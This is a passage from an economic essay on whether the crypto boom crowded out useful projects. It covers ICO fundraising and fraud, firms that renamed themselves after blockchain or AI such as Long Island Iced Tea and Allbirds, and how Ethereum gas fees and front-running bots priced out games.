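Some projects respond by making people hold tokens. Filecoin, a network for renting out spare disk space, requires storage providers to lock up tokens as a deposit, which they can lose if they fail to keep customers' files. The deposit has a practical purpose, and it also lowers velocity. But in the example above, locking up 80% of the tokens raises their total value only to $25 million, and reaching $500 million would require locking up 99%.

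Owners also want payment for locking up their tokens. If the project pays them in newly created tokens, it dilutes everyone else's. If it pays them from the service's income, the token becomes more valuable, but for the same reason a share is valuable. A 5% commission on $100 million of annual sales is $5 million, which investors who pay 20 times annual income would value at $100 million. Such a token can be a sensible investment, but it is also more likely to count as a security under American law, which many founders were trying to avoid.

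### How much the sales raised

Nobody kept an official count of the money raised in initial coin offerings (ICOs). Holden and Malani put the total at $6.5 billion for 2017 and nearly $33.4 billion for all ICOs up to December 2018, which implies up to $27 billion in 2018. The tracking site CoinSchedule counted a little over $21 billion from more than 1,000 sales in 2018, according to *Please, do not decentralize the Internet with (permissionless) blockchains!* (Garcia Lopez, Montresor and Datta, 2019). The trackers disagreed about which sales to include, and many relied on projects' own reports.

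Buyers often paid in ether, whose price rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to about $1,400 a year later. Much of the money was therefore recent profit on ether. Projects that kept their ether lost most of their budget when its price fell below $100 in December 2018.

Two sales, EOS and Telegram, brought in about a sixth of the $33.4 billion.

Block.one, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, sold 900 million EOS tokens between June 2017 and June 2018. It raised $4.1 billion, according to CoinDesk's *EOS Maker Block.One Settles With SEC Over Unregistered Securities Sale* (2019). According to the SEC (2019), the company said it would spend the money on general expenses, developing blockchain software and promoting blockchains that used it. Under Block.one's terms, the tokens had no rights, uses or purpose. Buyers could resell them freely, and trading began soon after Block.one distributed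 the first batch, about a year before the EOS network existed.

Block.one delivered the software, and the EOS network opened in June 2018. Users didn't have to pay a gas fee for each transaction, and for a while the network attracted many decentralised applications, a large share of them gambling games. The average buyer had paid about $4.50 a token. The price peaked above $20 in April 2018 and fell to around $2.50 by the end of the year. In 2021 Block.one put $100 million and 164,000 bitcoins into Bullish, a new exchange for trading tokens. Those bitcoins were worth more than twice what the ICO had raised. Later that year the network's operators cut off Block.one's remaining allotment of tokens, complaining that it had neglected EOS. The network was renamed Vaulta in 2025.

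The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion by selling 171 buyers 2.9 billion Grams, tokens intended for payments on a new network. Telegram told the buyers to expect listings on major exchanges and mentioned a possible discount to the average public price, according to the law firm Freshfields. The SEC sued in October 2019, before Telegram had delivered any Grams, and a federal court blocked delivery in March 2020. The judge found that the SEC could probably prove that the sales were part of a larger scheme to pass unregistered securities on to the public.

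Telegram agreed to return $1.224 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty (SEC, *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty*, 2020). The repayment was 72% of what the company had raised. Outside programmers built on Telegram's published code and launched the network as TON, which Telegram adopted for its app in 2023.

The Telegram case is some of the better evidence for Dixon's argument that securities law held back useful tokens. The app had about 400 million monthly users in 2020, so the Gram might have found a use that most tokens never did. Block.one, by contrast, had sold openly to the public for a year and settled with the SEC for $24 million, or 0.58% of what it had raised. However, Telegram's pitch to its buyers shows why the SEC saw the Gram as an investment rather than a means of payment, since few people need several million dollars'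 worth of Grams for personal payments.

### Returns, survival and fraud

Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that buying in an ICO and selling on the first day of trading returned an average of 179% across 416 tokens that reached an exchange within 60 days. Returns varied widely. In their larger group of 609 listed tokens, the mean return to the first opening price was 246%, but the median was only 21%.

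Most ICOs never led to an exchange listing. Benedetti and Kostovetsky calculated that an investor who put the same amount into each of 1,619 ICOs would have lost 28% if every unlisted token were a total loss. That assumption overstates the loss, since some of the sales without a listing refunded their buyers or never took place. Even under that assumption, an investor who put money into each ICO in proportion to the amount it raised would have gained 90%, because most of the money went into tokens that reached an exchange.

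Prices kept rising after listing, too. Over the first 30 trading days, the average token beat the wider token market by 48%. But the data end in spring 2018, before most of the crash. Buyers who sold on the first day profited from people who bought on the exchange, and those who held until December generally lost heavily.

To estimate survival, Benedetti and Kostovetsky checked whether each project was still tweeting in the fifth month after its sale. Only 44.2% were:

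| Outcome of the sale | Projects | Silent on Twitter in the fifth month |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no money raised, no listing | 694 | 83% |
| Raised money, no listing | 420 | 52% |
| Listed on an exchange | 440 | 16% |

Nearly half of the projects in the overall figure had reported raising no money, though people often cite it as proof that most ICOs failed within months. Among projects with a listed token, five in six were still active after five months. However, that is a short time, and the measure of activity was tweeting, which is very weak evidence of a working product.

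Howell, Niessner and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, used a more demanding measure, which was whether the business avoided failure and took on more employees. Their sample covered more than 1,500 ICOs that raised $12.9 billion. Projects did better if they disclosed more, showed signs of quality and made credible commitments to the work. Howell and colleagues also used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect, and found that an exchange listing led to more hiring. This is an important point against the crowding-out argument, since it suggests that the ability to trade a token helped the business behind it. But hiring is an imperfect sign of progress, because a project with plenty of money can hire people without ever finding customers.

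Fraud took several forms. In July 2017, hackers changed the payment address on the website of a project called CoinDash and collected $7 million in half an hour. A pyramid scheme in Vietnam raised about $650 million through an ICO and vanished. The founders of Centra, which had raised $32 million, were arrested in Florida on charges that included inventing business deals and listing fictitious staff. Benedetti and Kostovetsky believe "soft scams" were more common than any of these. In a soft scam, the founders pretend to work on the project, slowly abandon it and keep most of the money.

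In August 2019, *CryptoKitties Ran Wild on Ethereum First* (Kharif, 2019) reported that thousands of ICOs had turned out to be "mostly scams" and that a majority had gone bust, but it gave no count for either. Soft scams are almost impossible to count reliably, because an abandoned project looks much the same whether its founders were dishonest or merely failed.

### Where the programmers and venture money went

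If ICOs crowded out useful work, programmers and investors should have left other blockchain projects for token sales. The evidence on this is thin.

American venture funds alone invested more than $80 billion in 2017, much of it in internet and software companies. Holden and Malani's claim that ICOs raised more that year than venture capitalists invested in all internet projects therefore cannot be right for venture capital as a whole, though it may hold for the earliest funding rounds. ICOs raised too little to deprive start-ups in general of funding, but they could have drawn money away from blockchain companies that had no token to sell. Several investors told Winecoff and Lenhard in 2022 that their backers preferred companies with tokens, but this is testimony from a few people about a later boom.

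The best-known count of blockchain programmers comes from Electric Capital, a venture firm that invests in tokens and tracks public code. In early 2019 it found about 4,000 people a month contributing to open blockchain projects, roughly double the number two years before. The boom evidently attracted programmers to the field. But the count excludes private code, where most corporate ledgers were built, so it cannot show whether those projects lost staff. Kharif quotes an investor, Jeff Dorman, who thought some programmers were putting off building on Ethereum because the network was short of capacity, not because ICOs had hired them away.

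### The case for token sales

Ethereum is the strongest example in favour of ICOs. Its founders raised about $18 million in 2014 by selling ether, and the network started in July 2015. Venture funds might have paid for it, but they would have wanted shares in a company, and the founders wanted a network that no company owned.

Tokens can also pay people to keep their computers connected to a shared network, and reward early members if the network grows. The lack of such payment ruined earlier attempts at shared networks. Garcia Lopez and colleagues describe how users of file-sharing systems such as Gnutella took what they wanted and left, because nobody paid them to stay connected. Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a token sale can show founders, before they build a service, how much customers value it.

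This last benefit depends on who is buying. Bids reveal something about demand for the service only if they come from customers who intend to spend the tokens, since speculators bid based on what they expect other speculators to pay. Garcia Lopez and colleagues also doubt that payment in tokens is enough to build a good storage or computing network, because a volatile token makes prices unpredictable for customers and providers, while cloud companies offer stable prices and better performance.

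Ethereum's sale also differed from most of those that copied it, because buyers in 2014 could not transfer their ether until the network was running, almost a year later. Filecoin, which raised more than $200 million in 2017, likewise kept its investors waiting until its network opened in October 2020. Both projects built what they had promised. Two examples are too few to prove that the wait was the reason, but it did prevent investors from selling their tokens while a project was still only a white paper. Once Ethereum was running, its first large-scale use was selling other projects' tokens.

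## Companies that renamed themselves after blockchain, and later after AI

A company listed on a stock exchange could profit from the token boom without issuing a token. In 2017 dozens of them announced plans involving blockchain, and some changed their names to match. Croe, which sold women's fitness clothing, became The Crypto Company. Bioptix, which had worked on veterinary products, became Riot Blockchain. The most famous of these companies made bottled iced tea.

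These companies had ordinary shares, so American securities law applied to them in full. They show how speculators behaved under the disclosure rules that most token sellers avoided.

### Long Island Iced Tea

On 21 December 2017, four days after bitcoin's peak, Long Island Iced Tea Corp. (2017) announced that it would become Long Blockchain Corp. and look for blockchain businesses to invest in, while still selling drinks through a subsidiary. It described three possible partners: a developer of blockchain software for banks, a currency-trading firm in London, and a new platform for smart contracts. It said it had no agreement with any of them and might never reach one.

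Accounts of the jump in the share price range from about 200% to 500%, mostly because they use prices from different times. Before the market opened, the shares traded near $13, about 433% above the previous day's close, according to Business Insider's *The Long Island Iced Tea company said it's pivoting to blockchain* (2017), which implies a previous close of about $2.44. The shares ended the day at $6.91, up more than 180%, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) in a later insider-trading case. The closing figure is the best measure because few shares trade before the market opens.

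The SEC also gives a peak gain of 388% during the day, but it may have mistakenly used the high as a percentage of the previous close. Press reports at the time put the high at 289% above that close, which is 389% of it.

Even after the jump, Fortune (2018) put the company's market value at no more than $67.4 million. In January 2018 it planned to spend up to $4.2 million on computers that another firm would run to mine bitcoin. It called off the share sale that would have funded the purchase, then dropped the purchase too. According to Newsday, it still hoped to merge with a firm called Stater. FX News Group reported in *SEC revokes registration of Long Blockchain Corp securities* (2021) that the blockchain business "never became operational".

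In February 2018, Nasdaq's staff decided to remove the shares from the exchange, saying the company had made public statements "designed to mislead investors". The company appealed, but a panel turned it down on 10 April. The shares fell 37% the next day to $1.10, according to Fox Business' *Nasdaq to delist Long Blockchain as pivot from tea fizzles*. That was less than half their price before the name change. Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares that week and formally removed them on 18 June, the date given in its *Delisting Determination* (2018). The shares still traded outside the exchange until February 2021, when the SEC revoked their registration because the company had stopped filing financial reports.

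In July 2021 the SEC charged three men with insider trading. It alleged that Eric Watson, the company's controlling shareholder, had shown a draft of the announcement to a broker, Oliver-Barret Lindsay, who told a friend, Gannon Giguiere. Giguiere allegedly bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within two hours of it, making $162,500. Giguiere agreed in 2023 to pay a $325,000 penalty, twice the alleged profit, and Lindsay agreed in 2024 to pay $75,000. Neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Watson contested the case, and in June 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss it.

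The case weakens the argument that better disclosure rules would have steered money towards useful projects. The announcement made clear that the company had no blockchain business or signed deals, but people bought the shares anyway. Securities law was more useful afterwards, when Nasdaq and the SEC could punish the people involved.

The case is also weak evidence that speculation took funding away from blockchain projects with real customers. The company withdrew one planned share offering on the day of the announcement and called off another in January, so it seems to have raised little money from the higher price. Most of the gains went to people who sold their shares that day, at the buyers' expense.

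### What happened to other companies' shares

Economists measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then subtract that from what it did around the announcement. The difference is the abnormal return:

*abnormal return* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, *β* is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and *α* is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose a share has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.5. If the market rises 2%, the share should rise 3%. If it actually rises 20%, the abnormal return is 17%. One company might have had other good news that day, so researchers average the results over many companies. Some compare the share with an index or with similar companies instead of estimating *α* and *β*.

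*Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) reports a search of 8-K forms, which American companies file to disclose important events. The search found 736 forms filed between January 2009 and June 2018 that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. They came from 224 companies, 82 of which had enough data to study.

A company was classed as "speculative" if its first such form showed neither a track record in blockchain nor a serious commitment to it. These companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, alongside a new board member or a future plan. "Existing" companies reported something more definite, such as a product or an acquisition. Speculative companies made up 77% of those filing and accounted for the surge in filings after January 2017.

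Speculative companies' shares rose in the seven days around the filing, then lost most of the gain over the next 30 days. The existing companies' shares barely moved. In *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, a summary for a Columbia Law School blog, Cheng and colleagues suggest that investors may already have known about the existing companies' projects. They also found that reactions were stronger when bitcoin was doing well.

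*I am a blockchain too* (Cahill, Baur and colleagues, 2020) examined 713 blockchain announcements by companies around the world and found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day. Gains were larger for American companies, smaller companies, companies with speculative plans and those announcing in late 2017 or early 2018. Cahill and colleagues think investors confused blockchain with bitcoin and took bitcoin's price as a sign of how well blockchain projects would do. They acknowledge that something else could have driven both bitcoin's price and the companies' returns. General excitement about technology is an obvious candidate.

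Don Autore, Nicholas Clarke and Danling Jiang studied 207 American companies that announced their first blockchain investments between October 2008 and March 2018. The companies' shares gained 15% more than comparable investments on average, but about 10 percentage points of that disappeared over the next month or so. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* gives a breakdown from a 2019 draft of the research. Both periods in the table start five trading days before the announcement to include price changes from any early leaks.

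| Group of companies | Abnormal return up to 5 trading days after | Abnormal return up to 65 trading days after |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced blockchain projects | 32% | 18% |
| Preliminary projects | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Lowest-priced third of shares | 39% | 15% |
| Highest-priced third of shares | −0.4% | −1.3% |
| Announced after bitcoin's best months | 37% | 6.0% |
| Announced after bitcoin's worst months | 0.8% | 3.5% |

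Companies with advanced projects kept more than half of their gain, while those with preliminary plans lost nearly all of theirs. Investors were apparently right to see some value in the more serious work. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found almost no reaction to existing businesses. The difference may be due to timing, because Autore, Clarke and Jiang started from the first public announcement, whereas a company might mention an existing project in an 8-K long after the news was out.

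Cahill and colleagues, however, found larger gains for speculative announcements, so it is unclear whether investors rewarded serious projects more. Splitting 207 companies into several groups also leaves few in each, so a few cheap shares that doubled could change a group's average considerably. The link with bitcoin is better supported, because all three teams found it.

In *The differential impact of corporate blockchain-development*, Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021) examined what companies did after their announcements in 156 cases from January 2017 to July 2019. They reported no evidence that any of the promised projects had been delivered. That conclusion is probably too sweeping, since Riot was mining bitcoin by 2018 and later became one of the largest American miners. Riot started badly, though, paying more than $11 million for a company whose mining equipment was reportedly worth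 about $2 million.

Cioroianu and colleagues put the abnormal gain from speculative announcements at more than 40%. They also estimated that speculative companies with no background in technology became 1.7 percentage points more likely to default within a year. Credit-rating agencies had not allowed for the extra risk, so lenders as well as shareholders could lose money on these ventures.

### What an event study leaves out

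An event study measures how investors changed their valuation of a company. A jump in the share price does not by itself prove that they were foolish, because a good plan should raise a company's value. The later fall is better evidence of a mistake, but many of the announcements came within a few months, just before token prices crashed. If the crash pulled down all the companies' shares together, the 82 companies provide much less independent evidence than 82 unrelated cases would.

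Betting against small companies' shares is also difficult. A trader does this by borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. There may be few shares to borrow, and if the price keeps rising, the trader may have to buy them back at a heavy loss. The price can therefore depend on the most enthusiastic buyers for a few days while sceptics stay out.

None of these studies tested whether speculation crowded out practical projects. Researchers would need to know which projects sought money or programmers during the mania and failed to get them, and they would need a comparison, such as similar projects in a country or industry that the mania did not reach. Share price data don't include either of these. Listed companies are also an unrepresentative sample, because start-ups and groups of banks built many of the serious ledgers.

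### The dot-com precedent

Companies had also changed their names to benefit from the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares earned an abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot.

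Unlike the blockchain companies, these companies did not lose their gains soon after. The most likely reason is timing. The last of the name changes came more than seven months before internet shares peaked in March 2000, whereas many of the blockchain announcements came just before or after bitcoin's peak. A gain that lasts several months may only mean that the boom has not ended yet.

Cooper, Rau and three colleagues reported in 2005 that after the dot-com crash, companies that removed the internet reference from their names also saw their shares rise, by about 64% over 60 days. Investors were evidently reacting to the name both before and after the crash. Some blockchain companies also moved to drop the word from their names. Fortress Blockchain, a Canadian company that adopted its name in August 2018, applied to become Fortress Technologies eight months later.

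### Allbirds

Allbirds made wool trainers once popular in Silicon Valley, and its shares began trading in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion. By April 2026 it had closed all its full-price American shops and agreed to sell the shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April it announced that it would become NewBird AI. It had arranged $50 million of financing to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and rent them out. *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026) notes that the company had no experience in AI or in running data centres.

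Allbirds shares finished the day up 582%, after being up more than 700% at one point (Roytburg, 2026, *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*). They fell 35% the next day (Tangermann, *Allbirds Stock Now Crashing as Reality Sets in*). They were still worth more than four times their price before the announcement, but most of the gain was gone within weeks.

Shareholders approved the change of business in early June. On 17 June the company renamed itself again, this time to Smartbird, and doubled its financing to $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*). It had no customers or data centres, but its shares rose more than 50% that morning before slipping back. The new chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, said that "in a few months, people won't even remember the shoes" (Dellinger, 2026, *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*). At the end of July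 the company filed papers for a shareholder vote on proposals that included converting some of its debt into shares (Quartr). Converting debt means a company doesn't have to repay it in cash, but each existing share then represents a smaller part of the business.

Smartbird has a better chance than Long Blockchain had. Companies already pay to rent GPUs, and Carlsten previously ran the Danish centre that launched Gefion, the country's first AI supercomputer. But $100 million is a small sum for this business. Gefion, whose backers put in roughly that much, has 1,528 GPUs, and Smartbird would be competing with cloud companies that own hundreds of thousands.

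### What one renaming says about a boom

Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert Financial, wrote after Allbirds shares jumped in April that the market was pricing "the word 'AI'" as it had once priced "blockchain" and ".com". That reasonably describes the people who bought the shares that day, but it is much less clear whether it describes AI investors generally.

Allbirds became news because its shares rose 582%. Walmart and United Airlines had also been promoting their use of AI, but their shares made no comparable jump. Even in the blockchain boom, the gains were concentrated in small companies and low-priced shares, and the highest-priced third of the shares that Autore, Clarke and Jiang studied did not rise. The share price of a failing shoe company is therefore weak evidence about whether investors are overpaying for the large AI companies, whose customers and revenue can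 be examined. An event study covering every company that announced a move into AI would be more informative, particularly if it checked whether the gains lasted.

A case like Allbirds shows that some investors will buy on a name alone, especially in a boom. But it is almost no evidence of whether the technology is useful. Companies renamed themselves after both the internet and blockchain, and only the internet changed how most businesses work.

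Name changes also don't help much in predicting when a boom will end. Long Island Iced Tea changed its name within days of bitcoin's peak. But an investor who sold in July 1999, at the end of the period Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied, would have missed a further rise of about 90% in the Nasdaq index. By October 2002, the index had fallen to less than half its July 1999 level.

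## Ethereum's transaction fees and the applications they priced out

Ethereum's records help show which useful projects lost out to speculators, which share prices cannot do. The network stores every transaction and the fee its sender paid, and games, exchanges and memecoins all compete for the same limited space. Researchers can therefore see how each kind of application fared when traders bid up fees.

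### Why space is scarce

Every node on Ethereum has to carry out every transaction. If the network accepted many more transactions, ordinary computers could not keep up, and a few well-equipped companies would end up checking the record. Ethereum's rules therefore cap the amount of computation in each block. The demands on nodes have grown even with the cap. According to *Decentralization and the Law of the Jungle* (Halaburda and Obermeier, 2025), a computer with 8 GB of memory and about 50 GB of storage could once keep up, but a node now needs at least 16 GB of memory and 2,000 GB of storage.

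Ethereum measures computation in units of gas. Adding two numbers takes 3 units, and saving a new entry to the ledger takes about 20,000. A simple transfer of ether takes 21,000, and a typical smart-contract transaction about 184,000. In early 2021 a block had room for about 15 million units, and a new one appeared roughly every 13 seconds. Each block could hold about 700 simple transfers or 80 smart-contract transactions, so all users together could make about six smart-contract transactions a second.

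Until August 2021, Ethereum auctioned the space in its blocks. Users bid a price per unit of gas without knowing exactly what others were offering. Miners filled each block with the highest bidders' transactions, and those users paid what they had bid. Those who bid too little waited, and if the network stayed busy, nodes eventually dropped their transactions from the queue.

A reform that month replaced most of the bid with a base fee that the software sets. The target is half of a block's maximum capacity, and the fee rises or falls depending on how full the last block was. Cong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusion and Democratization Through Web3 and DeFi?*, give the rule:

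*next base fee* = *base fee* × (1 + ⅛ × (*gas used* − *target*) / *target*)

A full block uses twice the target, so the base fee rises by an eighth. Ten full blocks in a row, which take about two minutes, more than triple it. Users can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner. The reform made fees easier to predict, but block space still goes to the people willing to pay most for it.

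### Why a trader outbids a game player

The fee in dollars is the product of three numbers:

*fee* = *gas used* × *gas price* × *price of ether*

Users quote the gas price in gwei, or billionths of an ether. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, so at 5 gwei and $300 per ether it costs about 3 cents (21,000 × 0.000000005 × $300). At 100 gwei and $4,000 per ether, it costs $8.40.

| Transaction | Gas used | Cost at 5 gwei, ether at $300 | Cost at 100 gwei, ether at $4,000 |
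|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transfer | 21,000 | $0.03 | $8.40 |
| Simple move in a game | 100,000 | $0.15 | $40.00 |
| Typical smart-contract transaction | 184,000 | $0.28 | $73.60 |

The gas price in this example rises 20-fold and the price of ether about 13-fold, so every fee rises about 267-fold. Both prices rise together in a boom because the people buying ether are often also in a hurry to trade on Ethereum. Users could in principle offset a higher ether price by bidding fewer gwei, but Cong and colleagues found that they bid somewhat more after days when ether had risen in price.

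Ethereum's transaction fee depends on the computation required, regardless of the transaction's value. A trader moving $100,000 can ignore a $40 fee, which is 0.04% of the trade. A player buying a $10 sword would pay four times its price in fees. Games also need frequent transactions. Someone who makes 20 moves a week would spend $3 a week if the fee were $0.15 per move, and $800 if it were $40.

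Traders also have less reason to wait, because the opportunity may be gone in a minute. They can estimate what a transaction should earn them, as Halaburda and Obermeier point out, while a player has to guess how much fun a move is worth.

### CryptoKitties

The first application to congest Ethereum was CryptoKitties, a game that opened on 28 November 2017 and let players buy, breed and sell cartoon cats, each a unique token. Its share of Ethereum's transactions rose from 4% on 2 December to 11% two days later, according to Bloomberg's *CryptoKitties Mania Overwhelms Ethereum Network's Processing* (2017). Fortune (2018) put the peak at nearly 30%, with a backlog of about 30,000 transactions.

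CryptoKitties depended on other people's computers to complete each virtual kitten's birth on time, and paid them a fee for sending the transaction. As the network filled up, the game's developers doubled this fee to 0.002 ether, which was then worth a little under a dollar, according to CoinDesk's *Loveable Digital Kittens Are Clogging Ethereum's Blockchain* (2017). Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, thought the game might have pushed the network from mostly full blocks to full ones, but that it was not the only cause.

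Many people at the time had the opposite worry, that a game would crowd out other uses. Garrick Hileman of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance told the BBC that some people feared "a frivolous game" would do this, a remark Treasury Today reprinted. CoinDesk's *ICO Delayed by Ethereum's CryptoKitties Congestion* (2017) reported that one project, SophiaTX, delayed its token sale by two days because of the congestion. On a network with a fixed capacity, any popular application displaces others, whether or not speculators are behind it.

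Others were delighted that Ethereum finally had a popular application that was not a token sale. Phil Daian, a blockchain researcher, welcomed CryptoKitties as a use "beyond speculation". But the average cat was selling for about $100 by then, and one had just sold for more than $117,000 (Quartz's *The ethereum network is getting jammed up*). At those prices, many buyers must have been hoping to resell. Jiang and Liu later studied five million of the game's transactions in *CryptoKitties Transaction Network Analysis* (2021). In light of their work, City University of Hong Kong's *To Survive a Blockchain Game must be a Game First* describes the game as arguably "just a playground for speculation".

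CryptoKitties sales passed 50,000 a day in mid-December 2017. By September 2022 they averaged fewer than 100 a day, according to *Gaming and Blockchain* (2024). Gas fees were one possible reason for the collapse. Alesja Serada and colleagues thought that fees kept new players out, but also blamed the game's design, according to the summary in *Fairness in ERC token markets* (2021). Players could breed cats without limit, so the supply kept growing and each cat lost value. *Blockchain Games* (2019), a survey, explains the decline more simply, saying that people came for the novelty, were disappointed and left.

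Usage after the CryptoKitties boom supports the simpler explanation. Fees were low for most of 2018 and 2019. In early 2019, with ether at about $140 and gas at 10 gwei, a simple move in a game cost around 14 cents. Yet the same survey shows that all of Ethereum's games together attracted only 10,000 to 50,000 users a week after the boom.

The company behind the game, Dapper Labs, announced its own blockchain, Flow, in September 2019. One of its investors wrote that Dapper had struggled to make the games it wanted on Ethereum and had found no suitable alternative (AVC's *The Flow Blockchain* (2019)). Another investor named high fees and complicated user interfaces as problems (a16z's *Doubling Down on Dapper Labs* (2021)). Fees were modest when Dapper announced Flow, so they were probably not its only reason for leaving Ethereum.

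Flow's first hit was NBA Top Shot, a marketplace for short video clips of basketball players. According to *Limits to Orchestration in Decentralized Platforms* (Halaburda and Obermeier, 2023), its sales passed $400 million within six months of launch and had reached $1.1 billion by January 2023. Average monthly sales fell by about half after March 2021, from roughly $67 million to $32 million. Flow hosted 427 applications by early 2023, mostly games and collectibles. Cheaper transactions helped Dapper run a business it could not easily have run on Ethereum, but its biggest success was again a market in collectibles, many of which people bought to resell.

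### Measuring who leaves when fees rise

Halaburda and Obermeier provide the best evidence on crowding out. They collected every Ethereum transaction from July 2017 to December 2020 and matched them to 1,590 applications. These applications accounted for up to 85% of the network's transactions.

Simply comparing fees with use would have misled the researchers. On busy days, people use Ethereum more and bid more for it, so high fees coincide with heavy use and can appear not to deter anyone. To measure how fees affect use, the researchers needed fees to change for a reason unrelated to demand.

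The difficulty bomb, a piece of code in the original version of Ethereum, temporarily reduced the supply of gas three times during the period studied. The network's designers always meant to replace proof of work, and the bomb would force miners to accept the replacement by making mining exponentially harder. But the replacement was years late, and the bomb took effect before it was ready. Each time, blocks arrived more slowly, so there was less gas to buy each day and users had to bid more for it. The supply recovered when developers postponed the bomb.

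The estimate has two stages. The researchers first predicted the gas price from the strength of the bomb, along with controls such as the price of ether, the size of blocks and the day of the week. They then used the predicted price in this equation:

log(*gas used*) = *a* + *ε* log(*gas price*) + *controls*

Here *ε* is the elasticity of demand, so a value of −0.5 means that use falls by about 0.5% when the gas price rises by 1%. The researchers estimated an elasticity of −0.69 for all transactions on Ethereum. An ordinary regression on the same data gave −0.04, which would have suggested that fees hardly affected use.

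The answer varied greatly by type of application. The table uses figures from the 2023 version of the research. The last two columns are calculated from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| Type of application | Number | Elasticity | 95% range | Change in use if the gas price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and marketplaces | 464 | −2.09 | −3.32 to −0.86 | −77% |
| Gambling, social and health | 397 | −0.59 | −0.84 to −0.34 | −34% |
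| Energy, governance, media and storage | 177 | −0.48 | −0.81 to −0.15 | −28% |
| Finance, exchanges, wallets, insurance and security | 507 | −0.29 | −0.60 to 0.02 | −18% |
| Identity and property | 45 | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.46 | +6% |

Games and marketplaces lost more than three-quarters of their use when the gas price doubled, and finance lost less than a fifth. (The 2025 version states that a 10% rise in the gas price would cut game transactions by 9%, but an elasticity of −2.09 implies about 18%.) Use of identity and property applications hardly changed, probably because people use them rarely and for valuable things, such as registering a name once a year, so a fee that would be too high for a move in a game is still worth paying.

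In 2020 many new financial applications launched, the gas price climbed, and the number of active non-financial applications fell. Halaburda and Obermeier also saw less experimentation. Before the boom, many young applications failed and others replaced them, but once fees were high, hardly anyone tried. The researchers conclude that fees crowded out games, social applications and other practical services, and that their developers could do little about it, since exchanges could also write more efficient code.

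I find the result for games convincing in direction, less so in size.

When Halaburda and Obermeier analysed each application separately instead of adding up all the gas in a category, their estimates were +0.27 for finance and about −0.37 for games. The categories stay in the same order, but doubling the gas price would then cut a game's use by only 23%. Part of the difference between the two analyses may arise because the second leaves out days on which an application had no transactions, which are the days when crowding out was complete.

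The evidence for social applications and practical services is weaker. Their ranges in the table overlap with the range for finance, so the differences could be due to chance. The social category also includes gambling, which is not the kind of use that promoters of a new internet had in mind.

The data cover 1,279 days but include only three episodes of the difficulty bomb. The bomb also made everyone wait longer for a block, so if players left because the game had become slow, the method would wrongly count them as leaving because of the fee.

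High fees did not clearly cause applications to close, either. In a supplementary analysis of 399 closures, the gas price had no significant effect on the overall rate at which developers abandoned their applications. As fees rose, identity, gambling and social applications became significantly more likely to close relative to finance applications, but games did not. A game with few players can stay on the blockchain for years at almost no cost, so closures are a poor measure of use.

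Most of these applications had few users to lose, with the median one receiving eight transactions a day. Games and marketplaces together used about 5% of Ethereum's gas over the period, compared with 42% for finance. An elasticity also measures only how many transactions disappeared, not how much they mattered to users. Many of the games in the sample were collectibles games like CryptoKitties, so some of the activity that traders displaced was itself trading in collectibles.

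### Bots that profit from the order of transactions

Some of the highest bidders on Ethereum are bots that make money by getting their transactions placed just before or after somebody else's. They can do this because anyone can read the pending transactions waiting in a public queue. Researchers call the bots' profit maximal extractable value, or MEV.

The commonest target is an automated exchange, a smart contract that holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price from the amounts in the pool. A typical exchange keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 units of a new token, and Alice offers 50 ether for as many tokens as she can get. Ignoring the exchange's own charge, the attack goes like this:

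1. Without interference, Alice would receive 47,619 tokens. She has told the exchange to cancel her purchase if she would get over 10% fewer.
2. A bot sees her order in the queue. It spends 50 ether on the token and pays a higher gas price, so its purchase goes first. It gets the 47,619 tokens.
3. Alice's purchase goes through at the new, higher price. She gets only 43,290 tokens, or 9% fewer.
4. The bot immediately sells its tokens back to the pool for 54.75 ether.

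The bot has gained 4.75 ether at Alice's expense. With ether at $1,000, it could pay well over $4,000 in fees and still make a profit. If several bots spot the same order, they bid against each other, and most of the profit goes to the miner. The attack also turns one transaction into three, which takes up space that other people wanted. Someone breeding a cat in CryptoKitties can't match the fees these bots can pay.

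Halaburda and Obermeier ran a regression on 5.5 million bot transactions and found that the bots used more gas when the gas price was higher, which they interpret as a sign of bidding wars. But unlike their analysis elsewhere, this regression did not use the difficulty bomb, so a frenzy of trading could explain the result. It would attract bots and raise fees at the same time, even if the bots themselves had little effect on the price.

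Starting in 2021, many bots sent their bids privately to the people who assemble blocks. This moved some of the bidding out of the public queue, but the transactions still took up space in the blocks.

### Who could not afford the fees

Promoters often said that Ethereum would bring financial services to people without bank accounts. Cong and colleagues tested this claim by comparing the fee on each Ethereum transaction from October 2017 onwards with the amount sent.

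For transfers above $1, the median fee was between 0.16% and 0.33% of the amount, which is cheap compared with international bank transfers. For amounts below $1, it was 23% for ether and 201% for other tokens, so somebody sending 50 cents' worth of tokens would typically have paid about a dollar in fees. These medians cover the whole period, including years when fees were low, and they exclude people who decided against a transfer because of the fee.

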